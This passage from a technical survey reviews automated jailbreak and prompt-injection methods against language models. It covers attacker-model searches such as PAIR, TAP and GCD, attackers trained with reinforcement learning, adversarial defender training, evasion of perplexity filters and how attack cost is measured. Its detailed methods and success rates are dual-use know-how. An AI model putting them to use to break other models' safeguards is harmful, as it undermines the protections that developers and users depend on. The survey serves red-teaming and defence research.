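
The same team also used random search to win a competition in which the organisers had hidden a trigger of 5 to 15 tokens in each of five Llama-2 models. The vocabulary of 32,001 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens, too many for blind search. The trigger tokens had appeared unusually often in training, so the team expected their embeddings to have changed the most. They used the weights to narrow the search, comparing the models' embedding tables to find 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the other. Sixty-two tokens allow only about 9 × 10⁸ strings of five. Adding gradient guidance on some models improved the team's entry only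 slightly.

### A language model writes the whole prompt

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model to attack another. In its method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the attacker model receives a goal and general advice on strategies such as role-play, then writes a complete prompt. The target model answers, and a judge model scores whether the answer achieves the goal. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so only the attacker has the history.

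Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel with three prompts each, for at most 90 queries per request. On Vicuna 13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests, and the successful attacks took 10 queries on average. GCG succeeded on 56% with about 256,000 queries. PAIR also worked on some models without public weights. It succeeded on 48% of requests on GPT-4 and 73% on Gemini Pro, but only 3% and 0% on two Claude models.

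PAIR gained little from long refinement. Most successes came from the first or second prompt of an exchange, and exchanges of more than 50 prompts did worse because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. PAIR seems to have succeeded mainly because its first guesses were good, and its instructions influenced those guesses. Removing the examples of possible attacks lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76%, while removing the written assessment lowered it only to 87%.

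### Branches and populations

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four new versions of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards any that are no longer requests for the original information. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round. The search stops after a success or ten rounds.

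They measured the effect of each part on GPT-4 Turbo with 50 requests.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching lets the search drop a poor line of attack and continue with a better one. The off-topic check reduces queries to the target but requires extra calls to the evaluator. It probably also raises the success rate, because off-topic prompts can otherwise fill all ten places and leave no room for useful ones.

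An evolutionary search keeps a larger pool of earlier attempts. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, a program picks some random attempts and some high-scoring ones from the pool and gives them to a language model, along with their scores and the target's responses. The model then writes eight new candidates. To preserve variety, the program groups attempts by length and diversity and keeps the best one in each group.

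Scoring was the hardest part to design. If attempts are scored only as successes or failures, every failed attempt gets the same score, so the search can't favor the ones that came close and becomes random. Nasr and colleagues found log-probabilities unhelpful too. They instead gave the attacker model the target's output and a score from 1 to 10 assigned by another model.

The search was tested on AI agents that read text planted by an attacker. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without an added defence, it succeeded in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries. Against GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and the successful searches took a median of 58 queries. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed.

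Later work varies what the attacker model reads and writes. *EvoFlint* (2026), which searches for multi-turn attacks, gives the model full transcripts because summaries lose the wording that shows where an attempt went wrong. It also produces some variations without feedback, to keep the search from focusing too narrowly on the latest failure. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an AI agent rewrites the program that generates the prompts. *GPT-Red* (2026) updates the attacker model's weights, not just its instructions.

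### Why rewriting can beat the gradient

Almost all token strings are gibberish, but a language model puts nearly all its probability on text that a person might write. Handwritten jailbreaks show that some of this text works as an attack. A model that has learned about role-play and persuasion can propose similar prompts far more often than random edits do.

A rewrite also changes many tokens at once. In the earlier toy example, a language model could go straight from *blue blue* to *red red*, because it has learned which words belong together. It can also turn a plain question into a scene from a play in one step. GCG would have to pass through dozens of strings that mix the question and the scene, most of which would probably work worse than either.

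Finally, the attacker needs only the target's answers, so the attack can run against a commercial service. It also avoids the tokenisation problem because it submits and scores ordinary text from the start.

A stronger language model generally makes better proposals. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that more capable models were better attackers. Attack success fell sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker.

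Lüdke and colleagues show that good proposals can succeed without any refinement. Their attack, Inpainting, uses a text diffusion model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. The attack fixes the desired answer and has the model fill in a prompt that might have come before it, without querying the target. With repeated sampling, it succeeded on every request to Phi-4 Mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B.

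On the same three models, GCG succeeded on 97%, 96% and 70% of requests, while PAIR succeeded on 33%, 57% and 25%. Fluent proposals are therefore not necessarily better than gradient-guided ones, because a language model can write plenty of fluent text that is unlikely to work.

### Prompts the attacker model never writes

A language model rarely or never proposes some of the strings that would work. Mehrotra and colleagues reported that, against Llama-2 7B, GCG succeeded on 54% of 50 requests, TAP on 4% and PAIR on 0%. At least 27 of the requests therefore had a working string, but the attacker model in TAP and PAIR hardly ever found one.

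Fluent prompts could also jailbreak Llama-2. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 92% success rate against it for persuasive adversarial prompts, which are requests rephrased by a version of GPT-3.5 trained for this purpose. The attacker model in PAIR and TAP evidently wrote too few prompts of the kind that worked.

The 92% success rate required ten attempts per request, while a single attempt succeeded on 46% of requests. If each attempt had an independent 46% chance, ten attempts would succeed on 99.8% of requests. The chance must therefore vary between requests, and the average doesn't show that some need many more attempts.

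### Judge errors and drifting goals

PAIR stops as soon as the judge labels an attack a success, so a false alarm ends the search with a prompt that doesn't work. If the judge misses a success, the attacker model moves on from a working prompt. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three human annotators. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered false alarms the more serious error.

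False alarms accumulate over many attempts. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 200 as a success, and these errors are independent, a search with 90 attempts has a 36% chance of at least one false success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from five attacks on four models. Human raters considered 5,205 harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its other figures fit these counts.) On a balanced selection of the answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The study examined flagged answers, which are the ones a search reports. Judges would do better on all of an attack's outputs, because many are obvious refusals.

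These errors can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which sends many slightly garbled copies of a request, had the highest success rate before the correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. In the same paper, human ratings of harmfulness barely rose as the attacks continued optimising.

Rewriting can also make a prompt drift from its original goal. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a question about cutting down a stop sign that becomes one about repairing a fallen sign. The target model answers the new question, but the answer doesn't help the attacker. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, attribute the poor results of rewriting attacks to this drift. In their tests, Mistral 7B complied with 52% of requests sent unchanged, 50% after TAP and 42% after PAIR. Rewriting clearly didn't help, though these figures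 don't prove that drift was the cause.

### A diffusion model proposes single tokens

The method that Turbal and colleagues introduce, Greedy Coordinate Diffusion (GCD), combines fluent proposals with GCG's exact tests. It starts with 80 blanks and repeats these steps:

1. Pick 20 positions at random and have a text diffusion model list the 32 likeliest tokens for each, given the words around it and a description of the goal.
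2. Draw 64 of these 640 candidates.
3. For each candidate, let the diffusion model fill any remaining blanks in one pass, because the target model cannot read blanks.
4. Compute the token-forcing loss on the completed text, with a penalty for unnatural wording.
5. Keep the best new token and discard the provisional words in the other blanks.

The diffusion model proposes tokens that fit the context, and the attack uses the exact loss to select those that make the target answer more likely. With 64 candidates per step and up to 800 steps, it tests at most 51,200 strings, a fifth as many as a standard GCG run. It doesn't need the target model's gradients, but unlike PAIR, it does need the model's output probabilities.

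The table shows success rates on 48 requests, as judged by a classifier.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Inpainting | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 4% | 6% | 23% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 25% | 33% | 85% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 42% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Llama-3 70B | 4% | 21% | 17% | 29% | 71% |

The comparison probably exaggerates GCD's lead. Turbal and colleagues compressed the target models' weights to 4 bits and stopped every attack after an hour. On an uncompressed Llama-3 8B, GCG succeeded on 25% of requests instead of none. Lüdke and colleagues measured success rates of 70% for GCG and 100% for Inpainting on that model. GCD also has a second stage, in which it continues after the first success, collects at least eight promising prompts, and has another model choose the one to submit.

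Further experiments on Llama-3 8B show that GCD depends on both the diffusion model's proposals and its own exact tests of them. When Turbal and colleagues kept the diffusion model but chose among its candidates at random, the share of runs that produced the exact target string fell from 100% to zero. When GCG supplied the proposals instead, the lowest loss averaged 0.288, compared with 0.073 for GCD.

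The prompts stayed natural only because of the penalty, even though a diffusion model proposed every token. Without the penalty, their average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 78 to 949. Even when each word is plausible on its own, choosing the token with the lowest loss at every step can produce a very strange text.

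## Training a language model to propose attacks

PAIR and TAP prompt an attacker model without changing its weights, so nothing it discovers on one request helps with the next. Training the attacker model makes it more likely to propose texts like those that have worked. The training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the model can write a new attack in seconds.

### Learning from earlier searches

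The simplest training data are strings that a search has already found. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, noticed that GCG discards most of these and returns only the one with the lowest loss. That string may fail because the first token of the target is still improbable, so the model starts with a refusal and continues refusing. They therefore tested every candidate GCG had evaluated for 30 requests to Llama-2. The share of requests with a working string rose from 20% to 77%, and those requests had an average of more than 12,000 working strings each.

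Liao and Sun then trained a language model to write such strings when given a request. According to *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which presents a successor, the training data included 200 working strings for each request. For each new request, the trained model wrote 200 strings in about 4 seconds, and at least one worked on Llama-2 for 99 of 100 requests. On 56 of these requests, separate GCG searches had each tried 192,000 candidates and found none that worked. With 100 strings per request, the trained model succeeded on 54 of the 56, so working strings existed for nearly all the requests where GCG had failed to find one.

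Some of this gain came from sharing information between requests, which doesn't require a trained model. When GCG optimised strings for many requests at once, 257 of the resulting strings together worked on 45 of the same 56 requests. The 4 seconds also exclude the time needed to generate the training data. At the speed Liao and Sun report, running GCG on the 445 requests they started from would take more than 500 hours on one graphics processor.

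*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) alternates between searching and training. In the search phase, the attacker model suggests 48 next tokens for a suffix, and the program computes the target model's exact loss with each, plus a penalty for unnatural wording. The search builds four suffixes in parallel this way. In the training phase, the attacker model learns to predict the suffixes found by the search, which improves its suggestions in the next round. The method needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

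Training against a 7-billion-parameter model took about 16 hours on two graphics processors. With ten suffixes per request, the attacker succeeded on 87.5% of new requests to Vicuna 7B but only 7.7% of those to Llama-2. When Paulus and colleagues first trained the attacker on suffixes found against Vicuna 13B, its success rate on Llama-2 rose to 46.1%. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so both Llama-2 figures are probably too high, but the difference shows how much the attacker's starting point matters.

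### A gradient that bypasses the target

Training the attacker by gradient descent on the target's loss would be simpler, but the discrete tokens that pass between the two models again block the gradient, as Paulus and colleagues point out. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by training a model on its own output, using only a score for each attempt.

Let $q_\phi(x)$ be the probability that an attacker model with weights $\phi$ writes the text $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the reward, for instance 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. The attacker's average reward is $J(\phi) = \sum_x q_\phi(x)\,R(x)$. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla q_\phi = q_\phi \nabla \log q_\phi$, and therefore

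$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_x R(x)\,\nabla_\phi q_\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\phi}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(x)\big].$$

This is the policy-gradient identity. The right-hand side is an average over texts that the attacker writes, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The only derivative is of the attacker's log-probability for its own text, which is a sum over the tokens it chose and is differentiable in its weights. The reward enters only as a number, so the target can be a commercial service or an agent that uses tools. No rounding is needed, because the gradient changes the attacker's continuous weights and the texts it writes already consist of discrete tokens.

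Training the attacker from rewards gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient. A gradient with respect to the input has an entry for every possible token at every position, whereas a reward is a single number for the whole text. Suppose the attacker writes one token, *red* with probability $p$ and *blue* otherwise, and only *red* works. If its one adjustable weight is the log-odds of *red*, each success contributes $1-p$ to the estimate and each failure contributes 0. The average is the true gradient, $p(1-p)$, but the standard deviation of a single attempt is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times as large. Estimating the gradient to within 10% therefore takes about 400 attempts when $p$ = 0.2 and about a million when $p$ = 10⁻⁴.

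Paulus and colleagues tried PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and left it out of their main comparison because it performed poorly. Many later attackers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same goal. The attacker writes $K$ texts for one goal, and the algorithm replaces each reward with

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}.$$

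Training makes texts that did better than the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If one text out of 16 works, its value is about 3.87 and each failure's is about −0.26. If eight work, each success has a value of 1 and each failure −1. Subtracting the average reduces the noise, since the attacker gets little credit for succeeding at a goal where nearly everything succeeds.

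### When every attempt fails

*Learning to Inject* (2026), which uses GRPO to attack AI agents, states that comparing attempts within a group provides a useful signal even when all the rewards are low. This is true only if the rewards differ. When all 16 attempts in a group score zero, each score equals the average, and the attacker learns nothing from them.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the probability that a group contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it is

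$$1 - (1-p)^K - p^K.$$

With $p$ = 10⁻⁴ and groups of 16, this is 0.0016, or one group in 625. The attacker therefore makes about 10,000 attempts for every group it can learn from. Groups of 64 are informative about four times as often but also take four times as many attempts, so enlarging the groups doesn't reduce that number.

A full training run may not be enough either. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against planted instructions, describes the published training schedule of an attacker called PISmith. The schedule covers 280 task combinations ten times, with a group of 16 attempts at each combination every time, for a total of 2,800 groups. If each attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴, only four or five groups would provide any training signal.

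Training can also go wrong when only a few attacks succeed. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) found that under ordinary GRPO, the attacker model converged on the wording of the few prompts that worked, and its output became repetitive before it had found an approach that worked widely. PISmith therefore rewards varied output whenever variety falls below a threshold, and gives rare successes up to five times their normal weight. Both changes help when successes are scarce, but not when there are none.

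One remedy is a graded reward, which scores some failures higher than others, so an attacker can improve its prompts before any of them succeed. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score the target's answers from 0 to 1 and to score the attacker's prompts for coherence and faithfulness to the goal. But an attacker can also exploit the scoring. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) note that a classifier may give gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 or 0.3, which is enough to train an attacker to write gibberish.

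Another remedy is to start training on easier cases. In mathematics, those are simpler problems, but the difficulty of planting instructions depends mostly on the target model. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and trained a small attacker, Qwen3-4B, against a series of increasingly robust targets, using PISmith's algorithm at every stage. The table shows the share of 560 test cases in which at least one of ten prompts worked on two OpenAI models.

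| Targets during training, in order | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under test | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

An attacker trained on a weak target, GPT-4o-mini, still had almost no success on Luna, so the next stage of training again began without a signal. Yin and colleagues check for this by testing the attacker on the next target before training continues, and they choose an easier target if it never succeeds. Functional homotopy similarly moves through weakened copies of a model, but it needs the model's weights, whereas Yin and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers.

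### One attack or many

An attacker that maximises its average reward gains nothing from varying its attacks. Suppose three attacks work 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. Using the first one every time earns the highest average reward, even though a developer would want to know about all three.

Kwon and colleagues measured how varied attackers' successful prompts were on a small Qwen model. They drew 1,024 prompts from each attacker and grouped the successful ones by meaning. An attacker trained with PPO succeeded 92% of the time, but its successful prompts formed only three groups.

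A generative flow network (GFlowNet) instead learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$q_\phi(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x R(x).$$

In the example, the network would use the three attacks 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. Its average success rate would be 77% instead of 90%, but it would reveal every weakness. The usual training method minimises $(\log Z + \log q_\phi(x) - \log R(x))^2$. The network has to estimate $Z$, a sum over all possible texts, as it learns. Poor estimates make training unstable and can cause the collapse the method is meant to prevent.

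The stabilised version by Kwon and colleagues compares two texts at a time:

$$\Big(\log \frac{q_\phi(x_1)}{q_\phi(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big)^2.$$

$Z$ cancels out because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If the rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, the attacker should write the first text three times as often as the second. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and gives no reward to texts containing very improbable words.

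| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stabilised GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Much of the improvement seems to come from the filter for improbable words. In a separate experiment, replacing the usual fluency term with this filter raised the earlier GFlowNet's number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Comparing texts in pairs then raised it to 108.

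The wider range of attacks was also more useful for defence. After Kwon and colleagues trained the Qwen model to refuse the earlier GFlowNet's attacks, the stabilised version still succeeded 22.5% of the time. When they instead trained the model to refuse the stabilised version's attacks, the earlier GFlowNet succeeded only 0.03% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker collapsed to a few ways of framing requests. Two techniques for keeping its choice of tokens varied did not solve the problem, and the researchers suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

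Another approach leaves the attacker model unchanged and learns which instructions to give it. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, combined 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 known jailbreak tactics. A network with only a few thousand weights learned which combinations to give the attacker, and the program never reused a combination that had succeeded. Over 10,000 attempts on Llama-3 70B, random combinations succeeded 8.8% of the time and learned ones up to 45.0%.

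### Goals outside the training set

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in words. For each goal, a large language model wrote concrete examples, ways to disguise the request, and criteria for judging the answer. They then trained Qwen3-8B as the attacker, using GRPO. The reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

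Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals it was trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on goals it had not seen. A version trained against a different target reached 38% on the unseen goals.

The fall from 85% to 29% overstates the loss, because Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model to judge the training goals and mostly fixed rules to judge the unseen ones. On some unseen goals, every attacker scored zero because the automatically written instructions had changed the goal, so the attackers were pursuing something the test did not measure. Success on some unseen goals peaked before training ended, which also suggests overfitting.

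### Training the defender too

If an attacker keeps improving, a developer can use it to train the target at the same time. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) uses one model as both attacker and target, and reports that this method, Self-RedTeam, reduced attack success by as much as 95% compared with ordinary chat models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender as separate models, switching between them every ten steps. The defender earned rewards for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests helpfully. They trained the attacker alone first, because resisting a weak attacker is easier than discovering new attacks, and the defender would learn little if it always won.

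They compared their defenders with Self-RedTeam and an earlier two-model method, AdvGame. All the defenders started from Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures show attack success on standard tests. One of these tests, DAN, is a collection of handwritten jailbreaks. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Training method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
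|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resisted attacks best but refused more of these harmless requests. On a second set of harmless requests, it answered 94.4%, while the defender trained against the 14B attacker answered 88.8%. That defender still failed on about a quarter of the DAN prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may be because it saw a narrow range of attacks in training.

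OpenAI does this on a much larger scale. It trained its attacker, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defenders, using as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI used GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that this model failed one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the earlier model as GPT-5.5. The two models presumably differ in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement.

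### Whose weakness a failure reveals

A trained attacker's success rate depends on its training as well as on the target. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained against Terra succeeded in 35.5% of test cases on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, which it had not been trained against. After further training against that model, it succeeded in 82.3%. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, PISmith and another trained attacker did better against nearly every defence with their full published training than with less training.

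The training record can help an evaluator interpret a score of zero. If none of the attacker's training groups contained a success, the rewards gave it no information about how to find a working attack. The 0% on Terra after direct training came from such a run. It mainly shows that a 4-billion-parameter model could not break Terra with the prompts it already tended to write. The same model reached 45.0% after it had trained on easier targets.

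## What a successful attack costs

The difference in resources two attacks need depends on the unit of measurement. Changing the unit can shrink the difference a hundredfold or even reverse which attack needs more.

### From passes to operations

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with $N$ parameters and an input of $L$ tokens, a forward pass therefore takes about

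$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations. With 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens, that is 1.4 × 10¹². A backward pass takes about twice as much, so computing one gradient takes as much work as three forward passes.

A standard GCG run has 500 steps, each with one gradient and 512 candidates to test:

$$500 \times (512 + 3) \times 1.4 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{17}.$$

PGD computes the same 500 gradients but tests no candidates:

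$$500 \times 3 \times 1.4 \times 10^{12} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{15}.$$

That is about 170 times less. The estimate assumes that both attacks run to the end, that the model recomputes every token for each candidate, and that no compute is spent checking the answers. It also compares the attacks after equal numbers of steps rather than at equal results. Geisler and colleagues' version of PGD, which works on mixtures of tokens, tests one rounded string per step, and this lowers the ratio to about 130. It also needed so many more steps than GCG that it reached GCG's results at most ten times faster.

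The compute an attack needs depends as much on the length of the text as on the size of the model. In one experiment, *Claudini* allowed each attack 10¹⁷ operations, less than a third of the GCG figure above. But the attacker's string and the target together had only 25 tokens, so on a 7-billion-parameter model this budget was enough for about 286,000 forward passes, more than a standard GCG run uses.

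### Queries, hours and dollars

In 2023, Chao and colleagues compared the running costs of GCG and their own attack, PAIR, on Vicuna 13B. They gave no price for GCG, so the table uses an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an A100 graphics processor.

| | PAIR | GCG | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | 10 | 256,000 | 25,600 |
| Running time | 34 seconds | 1.8 hours | 190 |
| Money | $0.026 | about $3.60 | 140 |

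The ratio is so much larger for queries because a GCG query takes less computation than a PAIR query. A GCG query is a single forward pass over a short text, and a GPU can process hundreds at once. Each PAIR query involves three models, two of which generate text token by token.

If a query means a message that the operator of a chat service can see, GCG uses fewer than PAIR. GCG runs on the attacker's own copy of a model, so the service receives only the finished string, whereas PAIR sends the service every attempt. This helps the attacker only if the service runs the same model or one on which the string also works.

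PAIR's figure of 10 queries is an average over successful attacks only. Each failed attack used the full 90 queries, and including these raises the figure to about 22 queries per success. The increase is far larger on Llama-2, where PAIR's successful attacks took 56 queries on average but only 4% of requests succeeded, which makes about 2,200 queries per success. GCG succeeded on 2% of requests there, or once per 12.8 million queries.

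Comparing attacks by iteration count can also be misleading. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gave each attack in its comparison 300 iterations and called the budget matched. GCG tested 512 candidates per iteration, while COLD-Attack, which follows gradients in a continuous space, worked on 8 strings at a time. Even if each of those 8 strings needed a forward and a backward pass, GCG used about 21 times as much compute.

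### Charging for every model

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put attacks on a common scale by adding up the operations of all the models involved. One step of PAIR costs

$$2N_T L_T + 2N_A L_A + 2N_J L_J,$$

where the three terms stand for the target, the attacker model and the judge. A template attack, which inserts the request into one of several prepared texts, has no attacker model and so no middle term. GCG has none either, but it adds the cost of its gradient and candidates. The table shows how many trillion operations per request each attack had used, on average, by the time it had succeeded on half of 200 requests.

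| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

PAIR's advantage over GCG on the 7B model is about tenfold, far less than the ratio of their query counts. Which of PAIR and the templates ranks higher also depends on the unit. On the ordinary Qwen3 4B, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests within ten steps and the templates on 86%, but the templates needed fewer operations to succeed on half of them.

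GCG took twenty times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model tested as on the smallest, mostly because the largest has 15 times as many parameters and so takes more compute to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that larger models resist GCG better. The drop in GCG's success rate after ten steps, from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, is better evidence for this.

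After extra safety training, a successful attack took more resources with PAIR and the templates but fewer with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in natural language, which GCG's strings don't resemble.

These searches were very short. GCG had at most ten steps with 128 candidates each, a two-hundredth of the usual number of tests, so "not reached" is weak evidence of what a full run would do. Still, GCG succeeded on half of the requests to Qwen2.5 7B with about a nine-hundredth of the operations in a full run. The figure of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations is for a search that doesn't stop early.

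The absolute figures need some caution. The judge had 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, read about 2,000 tokens per step. By the formula, reading those tokens alone takes 32 trillion operations, more than the published total for templates on any model in the table. Counting all of the judge's compute would raise every figure and make GCG's total look smaller relative to the other attacks.

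### Equal limits on compute and fluency

Attacks also differ in how natural their text looks, and a service can filter out gibberish. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, therefore measured success against total operations while holding every attack to the same limit on unlikely text. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, which gives a probability $P$ for every pair. Any eight consecutive tokens $w_1, \dots, w_8$ of the prompt then had to satisfy

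$$\Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7} < 38{,}276.$$

The left-hand side is the perplexity of the seven pairs. The limit is lenient, since 99.9% of ordinary text passes. Checking it takes only a table look-up, so it adds almost no computation to an attack.

The filter stopped nearly all the strings from GCG and from the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Boreiko and colleagues then changed both attacks to consider only replacements that pass the filter. Averaged over ten models, random search's success rate fell from 89% without the filter to 82% with it, and GCG's fell from 28% to 24%. PAIR stayed at 13% because its prompts were already fluent. Random search was also the most efficient of the five attacks tested.

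GCG did better than PAIR in these tests, the opposite of the 2023 result on Vicuna. The targets had a strict system prompt, and PAIR stopped after at most 60 prompts per request, so its 13% doesn't show what it could have done with as much compute as GCG.

In the same experiment, changing the defence increased the computation an attack needed without lowering its success rate. On 50 requests to Llama-2, random search succeeded 62% of the time under the limit on token pairs, with a median of 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Boreiko and colleagues then replaced that limit with a filter that uses Llama-2's own probabilities. The attack still succeeded 62% of the time, but the median rose to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations because the attacker had to run the model to check each candidate. A researcher limited to 10¹⁷ operations would probably have concluded that the filter protects better.

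### A discount for extra steps

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, put cost into the success rate itself. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of steps after the first and $N$ is the most steps the attack may take. A success on the first attempt counts in full and one that uses the whole budget counts 0.8. Their reason for the discount is that each call to the target gives the operator another chance to notice the attack.

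The tests covered GCG with 250 steps, PAIR with 20, and PAP, which rewrites the request once in a persuasive style. The table shows each attack's ordinary success rate, followed by its discounted score.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% → 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% → 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% → 60.8% |

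The discount moves PAIR from slightly above PAP to below it on Vicuna, and from clearly above PAP to just below it on Mistral. But PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, which is the maximum discount, so all its successes must have been counted as using all 20 steps, even those it found earlier. GCG lost only 15% to 16% because Menon and Cheng counted its steps up to the string with the lowest loss.

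The formula also divides each attack's steps by that attack's own budget, so 20 PAIR prompts lower the score more than 200 GCG steps do. With a common $N$ of 250, PAIR's score on Vicuna would fall from 17.0% to 16.98%. The discount on GCG also doesn't fit the argument about detection, because GCG's search runs on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no operator is watching. Reporting steps next to the success rate is useful, but this score mostly reflects how the experimenters set the budgets.

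### Costs paid in advance

Some attacks do most of their work before the first request. If preparation costs $F$ and serves $n$ requests, each request costs $v$ on average to attack, and a share $s$ of the attacks succeed, then

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{F/n + v}{s}.$$

Published comparisons often leave out $F$. *One Leak Away* (2025), for instance, reports the average time to generate a prompt "excluding any one-time preprocessing or auxiliary training cost", although its method requires a preparatory analysis of the model. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their accounting, which would count zero operations for a table of finished jailbreaks. Their figures also leave out the time people spent writing and improving the template that random search relies on.

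*Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports GCG's compute time on three models. Separate searches for 100 requests took 18, 24 and 22 A100-hours, while searching for one string to use on all requests took 6, 4 and 6.

| Number of requests | Separate strings, minutes per request | One shared string, minutes per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 360 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 36 |
| 100 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.8 | 0.36 |

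The shared string becomes cheaper after about 33 requests on this model and after 17 and 27 on the other two. These figures compare cost without adjusting for success rate. If the shared string worked half as often, the attacker would need twice as many requests to break even.

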